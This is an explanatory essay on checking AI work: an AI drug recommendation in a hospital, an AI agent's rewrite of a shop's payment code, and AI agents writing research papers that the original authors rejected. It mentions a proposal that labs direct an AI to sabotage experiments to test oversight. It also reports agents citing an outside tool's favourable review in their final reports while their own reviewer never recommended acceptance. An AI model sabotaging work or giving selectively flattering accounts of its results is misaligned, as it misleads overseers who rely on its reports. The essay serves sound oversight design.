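| The drug is dangerous for this patient | The patient's chart, not the system's summary of it | The pharmacist |
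| The order is for someone else | The patient's wristband and chart | The nurse at the bedside |
| A follow-up blood test is missing | The hospital's guideline for this drug | The pharmacist, with a list written beforehand |

The deadlines for catching these errors differ. A rapid dose is over within minutes and nobody can take it back, so the program, the pharmacist and the nurse must check the first three before the infusion starts. The pharmacist can add a missing blood test afterwards, as long as the test happens before the patient's condition gets worse.

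The program's check is instant, but on a busy night the pharmacist may not reach the order in time. Holding every such order until the pharmacist releases it can also harm the patient, because raised pressure inside the skull is an emergency. It would be safer to move these orders to the front of the queue and call a second pharmacist if an order is still waiting after ten minutes.

To measure the catch rate, the hospital could add fictitious patients to the queue. Some of their orders should have a wrong dose, some should conflict with the chart, and some should lack a necessary test. The dispensing system would have to block every order for these patients, whatever the pharmacist decides.

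The hospital can calculate the cost of preventing one error and ask whether that is acceptable. This avoids putting a price on a patient's life, which the rule for when a check is worthwhile seems to require and many people will object to. Suppose that 1% of orders are seriously wrong and the pharmacist catches 80% of those in time. If each review costs $5 and false alarms add $1 per order, checking 1,000 orders costs $6,000 and stops eight serious errors, or $750 per error.

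Checking the AI's recommendation is harder at night, when a pharmacist may not be available in time. Software still catches excessive doses, but nobody can check the chart or look for missing tests. During those hours, the doctor should choose the treatment from the hospital's standard protocol, without the AI's recommendation.

### A large code change

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the 20,000 lines of code that take payments for an online shop. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 50 hours to read them. The new version could charge customers the wrong amount, expose their card details, or leave out something the old one did, such as refunding cancelled orders.

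The shop has good independent evidence for the first and third errors. It can run the old and new programs on a year of recorded orders, without charging anyone, and compare the results. This would reveal a missing refund if any customer cancelled an order that year, but not a security flaw that nobody had attacked. The shop needs a security specialist to look for such flaws, with review agents to help. Relying on agents alone would be risky, since eight of them together missed about 9% of the known flaws in one test.

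The team can measure how well these checks work by planting bugs in a copy of the new program. In the automated form, called mutation testing, a tool makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and counts how many cause a test to fail. Code reviewers need to be tested with planted bugs too. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal that AI laboratories direct an AI system to sabotage experiments, to see whether their normal oversight catches it.

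The harm deadline is the release, and the shop can choose its date and release the program to a few customers first. Suppose the shop takes 100,000 payments a day and the new code charges one customer in 500 twice. A full release would overcharge about 200 people on the first day. A release to 1% of customers would overcharge about two, with an 86% chance of at least one case that day. The shop would have to compare charges with orders automatically, because customers may not look at their statements for weeks.

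Staging works much less well for rare faults. If the code overcharges only one customer in 100,000, the fault has a 1% chance of appearing on the first day of the small release. The team could easily conclude that the code works correctly and release the program to everyone.

Whether the harm can be undone also depends on the error. The shop can refund an overcharge, and it can return to the old program as long as that program can still read the records the new one has written. But it can't take back card numbers that a thief has copied, so the security review has to be complete before the first customer uses the new code. Other checks can continue during the staged release.

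Someone also has to understand the program well enough to repair it. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of what developers understand. Work would stop if the people responsible couldn't explain it, and after repeated failures the organisation would have to withdraw the affected releases. They define the work to be explained by its purpose instead of its size, so a team can't avoid an audit by splitting one large change into 100 small ones. For the shop, an auditor might ask how the program avoids charging a customer twice if the connection fails during a payment. If nobody on the team knows, the shop should delay the release, even if every test has passed.

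### A research conclusion

It can take a specialist to see that a research conclusion is wrong or unimportant. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. It then had to write its own paper, which was reviewed by researchers who had written the original.

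The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to tell that a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers. The agent considered six approaches, dismissed each within the first 14 hours, and concluded that looking inside the model gives no advantage over methods that use only its outputs. The reviewing author called this general conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

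An attentive reader could notice that leap without being a specialist, and so did the AI reviewer that the agent consulted. But the original authors also knew things that an ordinary reader would not:

- The method the agent recommended instead largely repeated two earlier papers.
- The internal signals the agent had tested really don't work, so the narrow result was credible even though the general one was not.
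- The code for a competing method was public, but the agent had written its own version, which might perform worse than the original.
- In the other paper, which dealt with personality traits in language models, the agent had failed to make models behave harmfully. Such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions, so a failure with small, handmade datasets means little.

Rerunning the agents' code would not have revealed any of this, because the numbers could reproduce exactly even if the experiment was too small to support the conclusion or the finding was already known.

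The AI reviewers raised many of the authors' objections but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove it was a good judge, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

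Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who ran the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one question, but newer models may do better. Anonymous peer review might not have been a better test, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

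Suppose a company is developing a warning system that looks inside such a model, and has to decide on Friday whether to cancel the project because of the agent's conclusion. A specialist could tell the company by then that the conclusion is too broad, but the decisive evidence would be a larger test on real data, which takes two months. Real data can change the result considerably. The agent's recommended method scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

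Reading the paper more carefully before Friday can't replace that test. The company could delay the decision, or cut the project to one or two people until the results arrive. It can use the rule for when a check pays to decide whether to wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the conclusion is wrong, that the test would reveal the error 80% of the time, and that cancelling a good project would lose $500,000. The test is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $120,000. If the test and the extra two months cost $40,000, and the risk of wrongly continuing a hopeless project adds $7,000, the total cost is $47,000 and the company should wait.

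If the company can neither wait for the later test nor reverse its decision, it has to rely on what the specialist knows and treat whatever only the test could settle as unchecked. The test may still matter for other decisions that relied on the same conclusion, if someone has kept a list of them. For example, the original paper on personality traits became public after the agents had finished, so a laboratory that had already used the agent's version could then have compared the two and reconsidered what it had decided in the meantime.
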